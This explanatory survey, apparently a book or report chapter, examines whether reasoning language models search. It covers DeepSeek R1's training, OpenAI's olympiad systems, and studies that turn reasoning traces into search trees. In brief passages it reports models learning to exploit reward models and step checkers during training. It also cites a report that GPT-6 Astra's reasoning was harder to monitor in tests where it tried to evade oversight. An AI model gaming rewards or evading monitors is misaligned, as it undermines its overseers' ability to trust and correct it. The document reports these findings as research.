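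| Readability: a program rewords the trace | Accuracy falls, because the exact wording was doing some of the work | Accuracy holds, because the ordinary meaning was doing the work |

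## What developers have disclosed about how reasoning models work

Developers know facts about their models that outsiders have to guess, such as what the reward measured, which examples went into training, and whether a program picks among several answers before the user sees one. These facts sometimes settle whether a system searches. If a developer runs a tree search around a model, the system as a whole searches, whatever the network does. When the developer only lets the model write for longer, the answer depends on the trace, which the developer may not understand much better than anyone else. Companies also keep details from competitors and like to describe their products in impressive terms. Their accounts are therefore good evidence about design but weaker evidence about what happens inside the network.

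### Guesses about o1

When OpenAI announced o1, it published accuracy curves and a few sample traces but said very little about how the model worked. Many researchers expected a tree search like AlphaGo's. In a text version, the model would write several possible next steps, a second network would estimate how promising each one was, and a program would extend the most promising one and return to an earlier branch when the estimates dropped. *Scaling of Search and Learning* (2024), a roadmap for reproducing o1, still treated search as one of the main components to build.

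Nathan Lambert, who worked on Tulu 3 and writes the newsletter Interconnects, published two incompatible accounts of o1 within three months. In the first, the Interconnects post *Reverse engineering OpenAI's o1*, he proposed that o1 does a shallow search. At each step of its reasoning, o1 would write several candidate continuations, rate them and keep the best. A process reward model, which scores each step of a solution and not just the final answer, would provide the ratings. Lambert thought OpenAI had merged this model into o1 itself. Ordinary users would get a fixed number of candidates, but OpenAI could raise the number in its own tests, which would explain the curve of accuracy against inference compute.

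Lambert's evidence was indirect. OpenAI charged $60 per million output tokens for o1-preview, an early version, although he guessed that the model was no larger than GPT-4o. Generating candidates that users didn't see would explain the higher price. In the sample traces, o1 also corrected its earlier steps, whereas previous language models tended to stick with their mistakes, so he thought o1 needed some kind of grader. However, an OpenAI representative had told developers that o1 was a "model" and "not a system". Lambert suspected that this description was incomplete.

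By December 2024 he was arguing the opposite. In Interconnects' *OpenAI's o1 using "search" was a PSYOP*, he tried to explain everything OpenAI had shown without assuming a search program or scores for individual steps. On this account, o1 writes one long chain of thought, it learned to write useful ones through reinforcement learning on questions with checkable answers, and that training is the only search algorithm involved.

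The curve had been the best evidence for a search program, because it seemed to show OpenAI turning a dial. Lambert pointed out that OpenAI could have drawn it without one. A researcher samples many answers to each test question in the ordinary way, and the traces vary in length by chance. The researcher sorts them into bins by length, works out the accuracy in each bin, and plots the bins in order. For a set of questions $Q$, one way to calculate the accuracy of bin $b$ is

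$$\text{acc}(b) = \frac{1}{|Q|}\sum_{q \in Q} \frac{\text{correct traces for } q \text{ in bin } b}{\text{all traces for } q \text{ in bin } b}$$

Suppose a model writes 100 traces for each question, and the shorter half are right 40% of the time and the longer half 60%. A plot of accuracy against trace length would rise, even though nobody told the model to think for longer.

Lambert added that each question needs enough samples. This matters because models write more on harder problems. In *DeepSeek-R1*, DeepSeek reports that R1 used fewer than 7,000 tokens on easy competition problems and more than 18,000 on the hardest. If a researcher pooled all the traces, hard problems would fill the longest bins and accuracy might fall with length. Even a balanced curve would show only that traces that happened to be long were right more often, not that the same model would do better if made to continue.

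Two guesses about OpenAI's methods complicate the second account. Lambert suspected that when a chain ended in a wrong answer, OpenAI used another language model to find the error and write a better next step, and he conceded that this resembles using step-level rewards. A reader suggested that OpenAI could have searched during training, picked the best of several answers, and written a single chain that starts with a worse answer and then switches to the best one. A model trained on such chains would write text that looks like search because its examples came from a search.

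Lambert also observed that when his team ran Tulu 3's RLVR for longer than was useful, the model began to write phrases like "wait, let me check that" several times in one trace. Outcome rewards alone can therefore produce at least the language of self-checking.

### What DeepSeek published about R1

In January 2025, DeepSeek described R1-Zero, which did well on AIME 2024 with no search program and no step-level rewards. This showed that Lambert's second account was workable. It also removed the main reason for thinking that o1 must contain something more, though it doesn't prove that OpenAI built o1 the same way.

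R1-Zero's traces were hard to read and switched between English and Chinese, so DeepSeek used a longer recipe for R1, the model it released for general use:

1. It fine-tuned the base model on thousands of worked examples in a conversational style.
2. It ran reinforcement learning on checkable problems, with a small extra reward for keeping the trace in one language.
3. It sampled many answers from the resulting model, kept about 600,000 correct and readable ones, added 200,000 examples of other tasks such as writing, and fine-tuned the base model on the whole set.
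4. It ran a second round of reinforcement learning for 1,700 steps. Only the last 400 included rewards from networks that predict human preferences, because the model learned to exploit flaws in those networks if training went on for longer.

In the third step, the model learns to imitate the finished text of successful traces, which is the kind of amortization Gwern described. DeepSeek's staff also shaped that text by asking for short paragraphs and a natural conversational tone in some of the examples. A "hmm" in an R1 trace is therefore weak evidence that the model is reconsidering anything.

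R1-Zero had no such examples, so it is the better test. DeepSeek tracked ten words that suggest reflection, including "wait", "mistake", "verify" and "check", and found their count rose five- to sevenfold during training. "Wait" was almost absent at first, appeared occasionally between steps 4,000 and 7,000, and became common after step 8,000.

These numbers are less impressive than they look. R1-Zero's traces grew much longer over the same period, so a sevenfold increase in the count could simply reflect longer texts. The surge in "wait" also came at about the time DeepSeek doubled the token limit. The model may also have seen this style before, since DeepSeek found that the web pages used to train its base model contained many answers written by OpenAI's models.

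To control for the last problem, DeepSeek applied reinforcement learning to Qwen2-Math-7B, a small model released a month before o1, so its training data could not have included o1's output. The trained model scored 22.3% on AIME 2024, against 7.9% for the standard version. Outcome training evidently helps even without o1's traces to copy, but the score alone does not show that the model learned to reflect.

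DeepSeek's best-known example is what it called an "aha moment". A partly trained R1-Zero was solving $\sqrt{a-\sqrt{a+x}}=x$. It squared both sides twice, reached a fourth-degree equation, then wrote "Wait, wait" and that it would reevaluate the problem step by step. In the published excerpt, it then started over the same way, by squaring both sides. The model had clearly learned to stop and start over, but it is much less clear from the excerpt whether it had a different approach to try.

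The paper later went through peer review at *Nature*. According to Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper*, the reviewers' comments led DeepSeek to describe its models in less human terms. The published version, *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025), still includes the "aha moment". Science News' *A look under the hood of DeepSeek’s AI models* reports that Subbarao Kambhampati, a computer scientist who reviewed the paper, thought it premature to draw conclusions about what goes on inside the models.

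DeepSeek also described two approaches that had not worked. One was the step-level checker from Lambert's first account. The team found it hard to define what counts as one step in general reasoning and to tell whether a given step is right. It also found that the model being trained learned to exploit the checker.

The other was Monte Carlo tree search, the method behind AlphaGo. DeepSeek prompted its model to divide answers into marked steps, then searched over those steps using a value model (a network that estimates how promising a partial answer is). It trained both models on the answers the search found, and planned to repeat this cycle so that each round of search would produce better models for the next.

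Text can continue in vastly more ways than a chess position, which usually offers a few dozen legal moves, so DeepSeek capped the number of extensions at each point in its tree search. The search then got stuck on mediocre answers. The value model also never became reliable enough to guide the search well, so the training cycle did not produce steady improvement. DeepSeek added that its failures do not show that these methods cannot work, and it accepted that tree search with a good value model can improve answers when the model is in use.

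A comparison in the same paper suggests why a single long chain was attractive. On 366 competition problems from 2024, GPT-4o solved 24.7% using an average of 711 tokens, and R1 solved 61.8% using an average of 8,793. Taking a majority vote over 16 GPT-4o answers used more tokens in total than R1 but barely improved the score. DeepSeek says this is because separate samples cannot build on one another.

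GPT-4o differs from R1 in much more than its ability to backtrack, so it is an imperfect control. DeepSeek-V3, which shares R1's base model but is not a reasoning model, scored 39.2% on AIME 2024, compared with 9.3% for GPT-4o and 79.8% for R1. Some of the gap between GPT-4o and R1 therefore comes from something other than long reasoning. Voting also raised R1's score to 86.7%, so external search still helped a model that already reasoned at length.

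### From o1-ioi's selection program to o3's own checks

OpenAI provided the clearest view of search changing places in *Competitive Programming with Large Reasoning Models* (2025). It compared o1-ioi, the system it entered in the 2024 informatics olympiad, with early versions of o3. The program around o1-ioi worked as follows:

1. It split each problem into the subtasks that the contest scores separately, and sampled 10,000 solutions for each subtask.
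2. It had the model write programs that generate random test inputs, and others that check whether an input obeys the rules. It kept 256 inputs that at least 75% of the checkers accepted.
3. It ran every solution on those inputs and grouped solutions that gave identical outputs.
4. It ranked the groups using a learned scoring function and penalties for failed tests. OpenAI tuned the penalties by simulating earlier olympiads.
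5. It submitted up to 50 solutions per problem, beginning with the hardest subtask and drawing on the top-ranked groups.

This is external search, and people designed every stage. Choosing which solutions to submit was the hard part. With 50 submissions per problem, o1-ioi earned 213 points. With 10,000 submissions per problem and no selection, it scored 362, just above the gold-medal threshold of about 360. The samples already contained enough good solutions for a gold medal, but the program couldn't identify them within the 50-submission limit.

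OpenAI then tested o3 on the same problems without the subtasks, test generators or groups. With 50 submissions, o3 scored 396 points. On Codeforces, a site for programming contests, o1-ioi was rated 1,807 without its selection program and 2,214 with it, while o3 was rated 2,724.

Part of the explanation may be that o3 tested its own solutions. Its traces show that when a solution was hard to verify, o3 often wrote a second program that tried every possibility. Such a program is far too slow to submit but is easy to get right. o3 then ran both programs on small inputs and compared the results. In the example OpenAI published, it generated random strings of up to four letters and had its code report any case where the two programs disagreed.

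When o3 tests its own code, it is doing in-context search with a tool. The model decides to run the test, a computer executes it, and the result goes back into the trace. This resembles the second and third stages of o1-ioi's program, except that o3 set it up without engineers prescribing it. The test is also a real evaluation of consequences, because it checks whether the code gives the right output. Every test passed in the published example, so it does not show the evaluation changing o3's choice, but OpenAI reports more generally that o3 refined its solutions after such checks.

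So some of the search seems to have moved from the program into the trace, but there are three reasons not to overstate this shift.

o3 had much more training than o1-ioi, and the version that took the olympiad test also had more recent data, so comparing the two models cannot isolate the effect of self-checking. Human contestants routinely use the brute-force strategy that OpenAI writes o3 "discovered", and they explain it in tutorials. Reinforcement learning may have turned something the model had read about into a habit, but OpenAI has not disclosed enough of the training data to tell.

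Third, OpenAI still used a program outside o3 to select its submissions. It sampled 1,024 answers to each problem and submitted the 50 that had used the most inference compute. This rule is much cruder than o1-ioi's and doesn't depend on where any answer leads. OpenAI reported a score with 50 random submissions for o1-ioi but not for o3, so it is hard to know how much the rule contributed to o3's score.

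Elaborate selection programs also remained in use. *Scaling Test-Time Compute to Achieve IOI Gold Medal with Open-Weight Models* (Samadi, Ficek and colleagues, 2025) describes one built around gpt-oss-120b, a model whose weights OpenAI has made public. The program samples many solutions, groups them by behaviour, ranks the groups and submits from them in turn, much as o1-ioi did. It reached gold-medal level at the 2025 olympiad. Because gpt-oss-120b is itself a reasoning model, the system combined both kinds of search. Samadi and colleagues note that companies claiming gold medals for their own models have often kept their methods secret.

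### Search in the products of 2026

Most current reasoning models have an effort setting. OpenAI offers up to seven levels, from "none" to "max", and says the setting guides how much the model thinks. Users cannot turn reasoning off in some models, such as GPT-6.1 Sol, which supports only the levels from "low" upwards. Going by OpenAI's description, the setting controls in-context search, or at least the length of the trace in which such search could happen. OpenAI has not explained how it trains models to respond to the setting.

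Open-weight models show more clearly how such a control can work. Tinfoil, a company that hosts them, offers effort settings for several, including the Chinese model Kimi K3.1 Pro, which always reasons and defaults to "max". The developer doesn't run these hosted models, so the effect cannot come from a secret program on its computers. In gpt-oss, the setting is just a short line of text in the model's instructions. Lambert suggested in December 2024 that o1 might work this way, with a prompt telling the model how long it could write.

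OpenAI also sells modes that appear to add external search. For GPT-5.6, it tells developers to keep the same model and switch on "pro" mode separately from the effort level. Since the effort level already controls how much the model thinks, pro mode presumably does something else, such as sampling several traces and combining them, but this can't be confirmed from OpenAI's instructions for switching it on.

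In October 2026 OpenAI began to let some subscribers send one request to several agents that work on it at the same time, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Begins Rolling Out Parallel Agents to Eligible ChatGPT Pro Users*. Users can inspect the results afterwards. An external search produces several attempts and then selects one, so if the user chooses the best result, a person is doing the selection step.

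Teams of agents are harder to classify. OpenAI's *Introducing the Agents API* (2026) describes a program that manages a model's context, runs its tools and coordinates subagents, and can run for days. The team is searching if five subagents try different fixes for the same fault and a lead agent keeps the one that passes the tests, but not if each subagent writes a different part of an application. The lead agent may also plan the search in its own trace, in which case in-context search directs external search. The announcement explains what the program can coordinate, but how often that amounts to search depends on customers' tasks.

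The clearest examples of external search are systems built for problems whose solutions can be checked automatically. Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve, from 2025, uses language models to propose changes to a computer program, runs and scores each new version, and bases further proposals on the high scorers. AlphaProof, also from Google DeepMind, searches a tree of possible proof steps in Lean, a language in which a computer verifies each step. Both systems meet all three conditions for search, whatever happens inside their networks. When such a system solves a hard problem, its success is therefore evidence about the model and the search procedure together, and gives little evidence about whether the model would have searched on its own. Google DeepMind has published how these loops work but much less about how it trained the Gemini models that AlphaEvolve uses.

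Outsiders who study in-context search depend on the reasoning trace, and developers limit how much of it they can see. OpenAI showed o1's users only summaries of its reasoning. Independent researchers who want to study complete traces therefore work mostly with open-weight models such as R1. Traces may also be getting less informative. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s new model aces the benchmarks* (2026) reports that when OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, it disclosed that the model's reasoning was harder to monitor than its predecessor's in tests where the model tried to evade oversight.

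## Reasoning traces analysed as search trees

When developers publish complete traces, outsiders can list the options a model considered and arrange them as a tree. For example, a model playing a board game might write that it could take the centre or a corner, and that if it took the centre, its opponent would block on the left or the right. The tree starts from the current position and has one branch for each of the model's two moves. The centre branch splits into the opponent's two replies, and the corner branch stops after one move.

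A tree like this helps test the third condition for search, that the evaluation determines the choice. A researcher can work out which move a player using the whole tree would choose and check whether the model chose it. A researcher can also delete part of the text and see whether the model chooses differently.

### Early comparisons with real search

In *Towards System 2 Reasoning in LLMs*, Xiang, Snell and colleagues (2025) looked for in-context search by reading traces. They compared successful traces from o1, R1, Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking and Alibaba's QwQ on a mathematics problem that OpenAI had used to present o1.

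They also produced text from an actual search. They ran a tree search around Gemini 1.5 Pro, an ordinary language model that had solved the problem in only 8 of 128 attempts. To judge a partial solution, the program had the model finish it 128 times and counted the correct answers. The researchers then wrote out every step of the search.

The o1 trace resembled the record of a tree search. Its steps did not always follow from the ones before, it kept returning to the same points, and it repeated derivations. A tree search produces this pattern because the program jumps between branches, and neighbouring branches often start with nearly the same step. R1's trace was smoother and contained more checking. Gemini 2.0 and QwQ seemed to write out whole solutions and then start over. Gemini solved the problem correctly, then solved it again from the beginning.

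Xiang and colleagues suggested that OpenAI had trained o1 on examples of search, so that its output came to look like them. They do not claim that o1 runs a tree search when it answers. Their guess was reasonable, but R1-Zero showed in the same month that a model can learn to stop and start over without its developers supplying such examples. Confusion could also explain some of the resemblance to search, since a person who has lost track of a proof also repeats steps and goes back.

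The program's evaluations were much more thorough than any visible in a trace. A single tree took up to 20 million tokens and cost about $100, whereas a model needs only a few words to write that an approach looks promising.

### Depth and breadth in four-in-a-row

*Extracting Search Trees from LLM Reasoning Traces Reveals Myopic Planning* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses the board game four-in-a-row to test whether models act on what they write about future moves. Two players take turns placing pieces on any empty cell of a four-by-nine grid, and the first to get four in a line wins. The rules are simple, and psychologists have already modelled how people play. The game is also less common online than chess, where a model may remember good moves.

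The researchers held a tournament of 27 models, counting different effort settings of the same model separately. Every pair played four games, for a total of 1,404. Only 14 models came with complete traces, so the analysis covers the 9,696 traces from those 14. They include R1, gpt-oss-120b and several models from the Chinese companies Alibaba, Moonshot and Zhipu.

GPT-5 then converted each trace into a tree. It had to include every move that the model explicitly considered playing and the replies the model expected, as in "if I play there, Black must block". It had to leave out descriptions of the board, such as "White has a piece in the second row".

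The trees were shallow. The deepest line in a tree averaged 1.78 plies (a ply is one move by one player), less than the model's own move followed by one reply. Averages for individual models ranged from 1.00 to 3.48 plies. Earlier research had put the depth of human search in this game at 4 to 6 plies.

Since people don't write down a trace, researchers inferred the human figure by fitting a mathematical model to the moves of experienced players. Collins, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *People use fast and flat simulation to reason about new games*, modelled an expert as searching about 5 plies deep, using data from people who had played for hours. The "fast and flat" simulation in their title describes how people approach a game they have just met. So the language models search less deeply than experienced players, but perhaps not less deeply than beginners. The comparison also leaves out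 any looking ahead that the models did without writing it down.

Models with larger trees won more games. Chen and colleagues separated breadth, the number of first moves considered, from depth. Breadth predicted a model's win rate ($p = 0.0025$), and adding depth did not significantly improve the prediction once breadth was included ($p = 0.82$). This comparison has only 14 data points, and models that searched more broadly also tended to search more deeply, so it cannot rule out a modest benefit from depth.

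There is better evidence that search helps in general. Chen and colleagues entered gpt-oss-120b at medium and high effort. At high effort, the same trained network used more inference-time compute, produced larger trees and won more often, as the pessimists would expect. However, the high setting also gives the model more room for everything else it does, including reading the board and looking for threats, so the larger trees may not account for the whole improvement.

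### Whether the deeper analysis predicts the move

A player who looks ahead should sometimes reject an attractive move because of the reply it allows. To test whether the models did this, Chen and colleagues wrote a formula that scores any position. It counts each player's pairs, threes and fours in a row that could still become a winning line, and adds a bonus for pieces near the centre. They then tried several rules for combining these scores over the tree.

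Let $h(s)$ be the score of position $s$ at a glance. If the model has just moved, the opponent will choose the reply that is worst for the model, so the value of the position is

$$V(s) = (1-g)\,h(s) + g\,\min_{s'} V(s')$$

where $s'$ stands for the positions that the replies in the tree would lead to. When it is the model's turn, the rule takes the maximum instead of the minimum, and a position with nothing below it in the tree simply gets its score at a glance. The weight $g$ lies between 0 and 1. At $g = 1$ only the ends of the lines matter, as in a classical game program. At $g = 0$ the player judges each first move by how the board looks right afterwards and ignores the rest of the tree. Chen and colleagues call this the myopic rule.

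For example, suppose move A looks worth 3 at a glance but its worst reply leaves a position worth −2, while move B looks worth 2 and its worst reply leaves 1. Then

$$V(A) = 3(1-g) - 2g = 3 - 5g, \qquad V(B) = 2(1-g) + g = 2 - g$$

The two moves are equally good when $3 - 5g = 2 - g$, which gives $g = 0.25$. A player with a lower weight prefers A, and one with a higher weight prefers B. Real choices aren't perfectly consistent, so the researchers made the probability of each move proportional to $e^{V}$. In this example that gives:

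| Weight on deeper positions | Value of A | Value of B | Probability of choosing A |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 | 2 | 73% |
| 0.25 | 1.75 | 1.75 | 50% |
| 0.44 | 0.8 | 1.56 | 32% |
| 1 | −2 | 1 | 5% |

A researcher can estimate $g$ from thousands of real choices. Chen and colleagues did this for 13 models, after excluding another that had too few usable trees. The weight was near zero for every model, and the myopic rule predicted moves better than the full tree in all 13. When only one of the two correctly predicted the model's move, it was the myopic rule 1,236 times and the full tree 512 times. In the earlier research on people, the full tree predicted moves better.

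The trees still helped predict which move a model would choose. A rule that ignored them and chose among all legal moves did worse than the myopic rule, because a model usually picks one of the moves it has written about. The trees helped most with models that considered only a few moves. Those models seem to make much of the decision when they select which moves to consider, and that selection probably depends more on learned heuristics than on search.

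A "myopic" model can also take its opponent's threats into account. If move A leaves the opponent with three in a row and an open end, the formula counts that threat when it scores the position, without looking ahead. The score can therefore capture much of what the next move would reveal. Models that gave more weight to their opponent's threats won more games. A weight near zero means only that the deeper parts of the tree added little to this score.

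The formula came from research on human play, so it might have suited the myopic rule by chance. Chen and colleagues repeated the analysis with a more general set of 15 board features. The myopic rule still fitted better than the full tree for every model, and the weight was zero for 10 of the 13. For the other three it was 0.21 (gpt-oss-120b at high effort), 0.23 (DeepSeek-V3.2) and 0.44 (gpt-oss-120b at medium effort). A player with a weight of 0.44 would usually choose B in the example, so at least one model may have made some use of what it found deeper in the tree.

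Errors in the trees could also make depth look less useful than it was. GPT-5 found 97% of the first moves that a human annotator identified in 140 traces, but only 84% of the moves at depth four. If the deeper parts of a tree contain the wrong moves, they will predict the choice badly even if the model relied on those parts of its search. Still, GPT-5 found 93% of the expected replies at depth two, so such errors are unlikely to explain the whole result.

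### Deleting parts of the trace

Chen and colleagues also tested three of the models by editing their traces. Claude Opus 4.7 labelled each paragraph as describing the board, analysing a particular move or announcing the decision, and noted how far ahead each move in the paragraph was. The researchers deleted some paragraphs and had the tested model name its move without further reasoning.

| Paragraphs deleted | Turns in which the move changed |
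|---|---|
| The final decision | 0.0–2.1% |
| The final decision and all analysis of the largest rejected branch | 0.0–1.2% |
| The final decision and all analysis of the chosen move | 32.0–60.2% |
| The same, but with paragraphs about first moves restored | 2.5–4.5% |
| The same, but with paragraphs about replies restored as well | 2.1–3.7% |

The large effect of deleting the chosen branch shows that the trace influences the move. If the models had settled on a move before writing anything, the deletion should have made little difference. However, they kept their original move in 40 to 68% of turns even without that analysis. They may have recognised the move from the board, or the remaining text may have pointed to it, since the opening paragraphs often list threats.

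Restoring the paragraphs about first moves brought back nearly all of the original choices, and also restoring those about replies made almost no further difference. Chen and colleagues conclude that the shallowest evaluation of each move drives the choice. This fits the near-zero weights, but the restored text may contain more than a shallow evaluation. If a model works through four replies and then writes that the move "looks strong", that verdict mentions only the first move, so it could be restored with the first-move paragraphs even though it came from looking deeper. The experiment shows that the model hardly needs the deeper text once it has the verdict, but the deeper text may still have shaped the verdict.

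To separate the two, a researcher could delete the deeper analysis and have the model write the rest of its trace again. Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025) recommend this kind of resampling in *Thought Branches*, where they found that hand-made edits to traces had small and unstable effects on decisions compared with resampling. They also warn that a model may repeat a deleted step. The models in the four-in-a-row study had to answer immediately, so they couldn't do that, but they were answering from a text they would not have written.

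Deleting a branch removes both the move and its evaluation. A closer test of the third condition would keep the move in the text but reverse its evaluation. Even so, the two kinds of evidence together suggest that these models search in this game, by comparing several moves and choosing mostly by how the board would look right after each one.

If so, they are poor long-range planners here despite writing about distant moves. Chen and colleagues suggest several possible reasons. The network may be bad at passing values back up a tree when the relevant text is spread over a long trace. Training that rewards only outcomes also puts little pressure on a model to stop writing analysis it doesn't use. Or the model may predict distant positions so unreliably that it plays better by ignoring them. In that case its short-sightedness is a sensible adjustment, and could fade as models get better at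 tracking the board.

### Go problems with known solutions

*TsuGO* (Bai, Ma and colleagues, 2026) uses Go problems in which the solver must find the move that saves a group of stones or kills an opponent's group. Each problem involves a small part of the board and has a solution that experts and Go programs have checked, so researchers can tell which branch of a tree deserved the most attention.

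The main test has 600 problems at three levels of difficulty. In one version, the model picks from four moves, of which the wrong ones are plausible near misses. In the other, it sees only the board and has to come up with a move itself. Gemini 2.5 Pro converted the traces into trees, and Bai and colleagues gave each tree a score for search efficiency:

$$E = 100\,\big[\,0.5\,(1-W) + 0.3\,F + 0.2\,(1-R)\,\big]$$

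$W$ is the share of the tree that lies under wrong first moves. $F$ is 1 if the model examined the correct move first and 0 otherwise. $R$ measures how late the correct move came up, from 0 if it was first to 1 if it never appeared. Suppose a model considers three first moves, the second of which is correct, and a quarter of the tree lies under the correct move. Then $W = 0.75$, $F = 0$ and $R = 1/3$, so the score is about 26.

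For comparison, Bai and colleagues tested two programs that certainly search. One is an unguided tree search with no learned estimate of which moves are good, and the other is KataGo, a strong Go program whose search is guided by a neural network. Each could explore 200 lines of play per problem. The first number in each cell is the result with four moves on offer, and the second is with open choice.

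| System | Accuracy on easy problems (%) | Accuracy on hard problems (%) | Search efficiency, easy | Search efficiency, hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1 (updated version) | 32.3 / 17.0 | 33.7 / 5.3 | 38.3 / 19.1 | 34.3 / 7.6 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 52.0 / 27.8 | 34.0 / 4.4 | 39.9 / 26.4 | 32.9 / 10.4 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 80.0 / 65.0 | 33.0 / 19.0 | 47.3 / 46.6 | 36.5 / 15.4 |
| Unguided tree search | 33.0 / 5.0 | 22.0 / 1.0 | 35.8 / 13.1 | 30.8 / 13.4 |
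| KataGo | 97.0 / 49.0 | 58.0 / 43.0 | 96.9 / 53.3 | 57.0 / 41.5 |

Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model from Moonshot, solved about half of the easy problems when the answer was among four options, and just over a quarter when it had to find the move itself. This drop suggests that finding candidate moves is a large part of the difficulty. Bai and colleagues report that in the open version, the correct move often didn't come up, or the model gave it less attention than other moves.

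However, part of the drop has another cause, because KataGo's accuracy on easy problems also fell by half. KataGo plays to win the whole game, so it may choose a valuable move elsewhere on the board when nothing restricts it to the local problem. Gemini 3.1 Pro beat it on the easy open problems, 65% to 49%. KataGo's lead over the language models is clearer with four options and on the hard problems.

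The models also had trouble evaluating moves they were given. On the hard problems, all three models in the table picked the right move from four options only about a third of the time, when random guessing would be right about a quarter of the time. Their search efficiency was also close to chance. They scored between 33 and 37 on hard problems, and a system that examined all four moves in random order with equal attention would average 32.5. These results are weak evidence about how well a model organises a search when it can judge the positions it reaches. In failed traces, Bai and colleagues found models misplacing stones and confusing coordinates, and looking further ahead would not correct those errors.

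"Search efficiency" is also a misleading name for the score. A model that recognised the pattern and discussed only the correct move would score 100 without comparing any alternatives. The score therefore cannot distinguish a perfect learned heuristic from perfectly efficient search. Much of KataGo's high score comes from a network that has learned which moves to look at first. The score correlates closely with accuracy (0.91), but that is expected of a measure that gives higher scores for attention to the right answer.

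Longer traces did not reliably improve accuracy. On easy problems with four options, R1 wrote about 13,100 tokens per problem and got 32% right. DeepSeek-V3.2, which Bai and colleagues did not count as a reasoning model, wrote about 2,400 and got 39% right. With open choice, the two models were almost equally accurate. V3.2 is newer, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of length, but it does show that a long trace can contain a lot of unproductive exploration.

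### Arithmetic puzzles and mathematics

Both board games require a model to track a changing position in text. *ReJump* (Zeng, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) studied the Game of 24, where mistakes are easier for the model to notice. The player has to combine four numbers with ordinary arithmetic to make 24, so the model can check each attempt by seeing whether the result is 24.

Given 3, 11, 11 and 12, R1 tried several combinations, including $(11+11)+12/3$, which makes 26. It later reached $(3-11/11)\times 12$, which makes 24. The researchers recorded the tree of partial solutions and the order in which the model visited them, noting each time it calculated, checked a result or went back to try something else.

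They compared R1 with DeepSeek-V3, and QwQ with the ordinary Qwen model of the same size. In both pairs the reasoning model solved more puzzles, but its individual attempts were not much more likely to succeed. It did better because it made more attempts, and more varied ones. For example, if each attempt has a 20% chance of success and the attempts are independent, five attempts solve about 67% of puzzles.

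This is probably the clearest case of in-context search in these studies. The model generates candidates, calculates the exact result of each, and rejects those that fail. Nobody has tested the rejection step by altering a result in the trace, but it is hard to see how extra attempts would help if the model didn't use their results. The search is inefficient, though. All five reasoning models in the study sometimes kept looking after finding a correct answer, and sometimes retried combinations.

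On MATH-500, a set of 500 competition mathematics problems, traces usually contained fewer distinct solutions than in the puzzle, and the best predictor of a right answer was the share of attempts that succeeded. This link is partly true by definition, because a trace with a single attempt has a success rate of either 0 or 100%. But it suggests that models solve many such problems by carrying out a suitable method correctly, with little comparison of alternatives.

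Zeng and colleagues also applied RLVR to two small models. Successive attempts became more varied in the model trained on the Game of 24 and more alike in the model trained on mathematics. We would expect this if RLVR strengthens search only where search leads to more right answers.

Gemini 2.5 Pro extracted these trees too, and human judges found about 80% of those from MATH-500 correct. On the Game of 24, its trees had a similarity of 0.94 out of 1 to the reference trees. But Gemini 2.5 Pro had also written the traces for that check from the reference trees, and people had then corrected the traces. Real traces are messier, so the similarity is likely to be lower for them.

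Repeated attempts are one sign that a search is unsystematic. Lu, Xu and Kankanhalli (2025), in *Reasoning LLMs are Wandering Solution Explorers*, looked for such signs on eight tasks that have standard procedures, such as listing all the arrangements of a set. They told models to write their steps in a fixed format so that a program could check them. On a Game of 24 puzzle, Claude 3.7 Sonnet tried $12+13-8+2$ at least three times, getting 19 each time. QwQ alternated between the same two ideas 90 times, until it ran out of tokens. Other models skipped parts of the space they were supposed to cover, or backtracked to the wrong point.

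Lu and colleagues use a simple formula to show why skipping matters more on deeper problems. Imagine a problem with $d$ successive two-way decisions and $m$ different solutions. Let $q$ be the chance that the model keeps the branch leading to a given solution at each decision. With unlimited time, its chance of finding at least one solution is

$$p = 1 - \big(1 - q^{\,d-1}\big)^m$$

If $q = 0.9$ and there are ten solutions, the model succeeds 99% of the time with 10 decisions, 77% with 20 and 15% with 40. A benchmark of shallow problems with many solutions would therefore hide the weakness almost completely.

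Skipping branches can do less harm than the formula suggests, because the formula describes a model that skips at random. Forty two-way decisions have about a trillion possible outcomes, too many to check. AlphaGo skips nearly all legal moves and still plays extremely well. Skipping is a serious fault when a task requires complete coverage, such as listing all arrangements. In other tasks, the harm depends on how well the model has learned what to skip.

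### Closed and newer models

These results come mostly from open-weight models that developers have since replaced, and they may not hold for the strongest models. The four-in-a-row analysis excluded GPT-5, o3 and Claude Opus 4.1 because it had no complete traces for them. The Go study included Gemini models but built their trees from summaries of their reasoning. A summary can omit options that the model briefly considered and rejected, so the tree may look narrower and more focused than the reasoning was.

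A narrow tree is hard to interpret even when the text is complete. Luo, Ren and colleagues (2026) found in *Capable yet Parsimonious* that newer closed models differ widely in how much their reasoning branches on competition mathematics, and that GPT-6 Astra's branched least. The tree would look the same whether a model searches less because training has given it a better sense of which approach will work, or compares approaches inside the network and writes down only the one it selects.

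## Experiments on what training adds to a base model

When a reasoning model abandons one approach and tries another, reinforcement learning may have taught it to do so, or the base model may have already done this occasionally and training made the behavior more frequent. A finished trace doesn't show which explanation is right. Researchers can investigate by comparing the model with its base model, or by training small models on search and seeing what they learn.

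### Pass@k and what a crossing would mean

Most comparisons with base models use pass@k, the chance that at least one of $k$ sampled answers to a problem is right. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability $p$, then

$$\text{pass@}k = 1 - (1-p)^k$$

and a model's score on a benchmark is the average over all the problems.

Suppose a base model has a 5% chance of solving each of ten problems on any attempt. After training, it solves six of them 90% of the time and never solves the other four.

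| Attempts per problem | Base model | Trained model |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 54% |
| 10 | 40% | 60% |
| 18 | 60% | 60% |
| 64 | 96% | 60% |

The trained model is far better with one attempt, but the base model overtakes it at 18 attempts. This crossing would mean that the base model could already produce right answers to more problems than the trained model can. Training would have made some of those answers much more likely and stopped the model from producing others. If training had taught the model a new way to search, we would expect the trained model to solve problems that the base model missed in hundreds of attempts.

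Even if the pass@k curves cross, the trained model may still search, because pass@k depends only on whether the answers are right, not on how the model reached them. For example, a model could learn to try the same three approaches in every trace, and extra attempts would then add little.

The comparison also gives the base model a lot of help, because sampling 64 answers and counting a success if any is right amounts to external search with a perfect verifier. RLVR runs a similar search during training, and a trained model that succeeds on its first attempt has amortized some of that search.

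### The crossings that Yue and colleagues found

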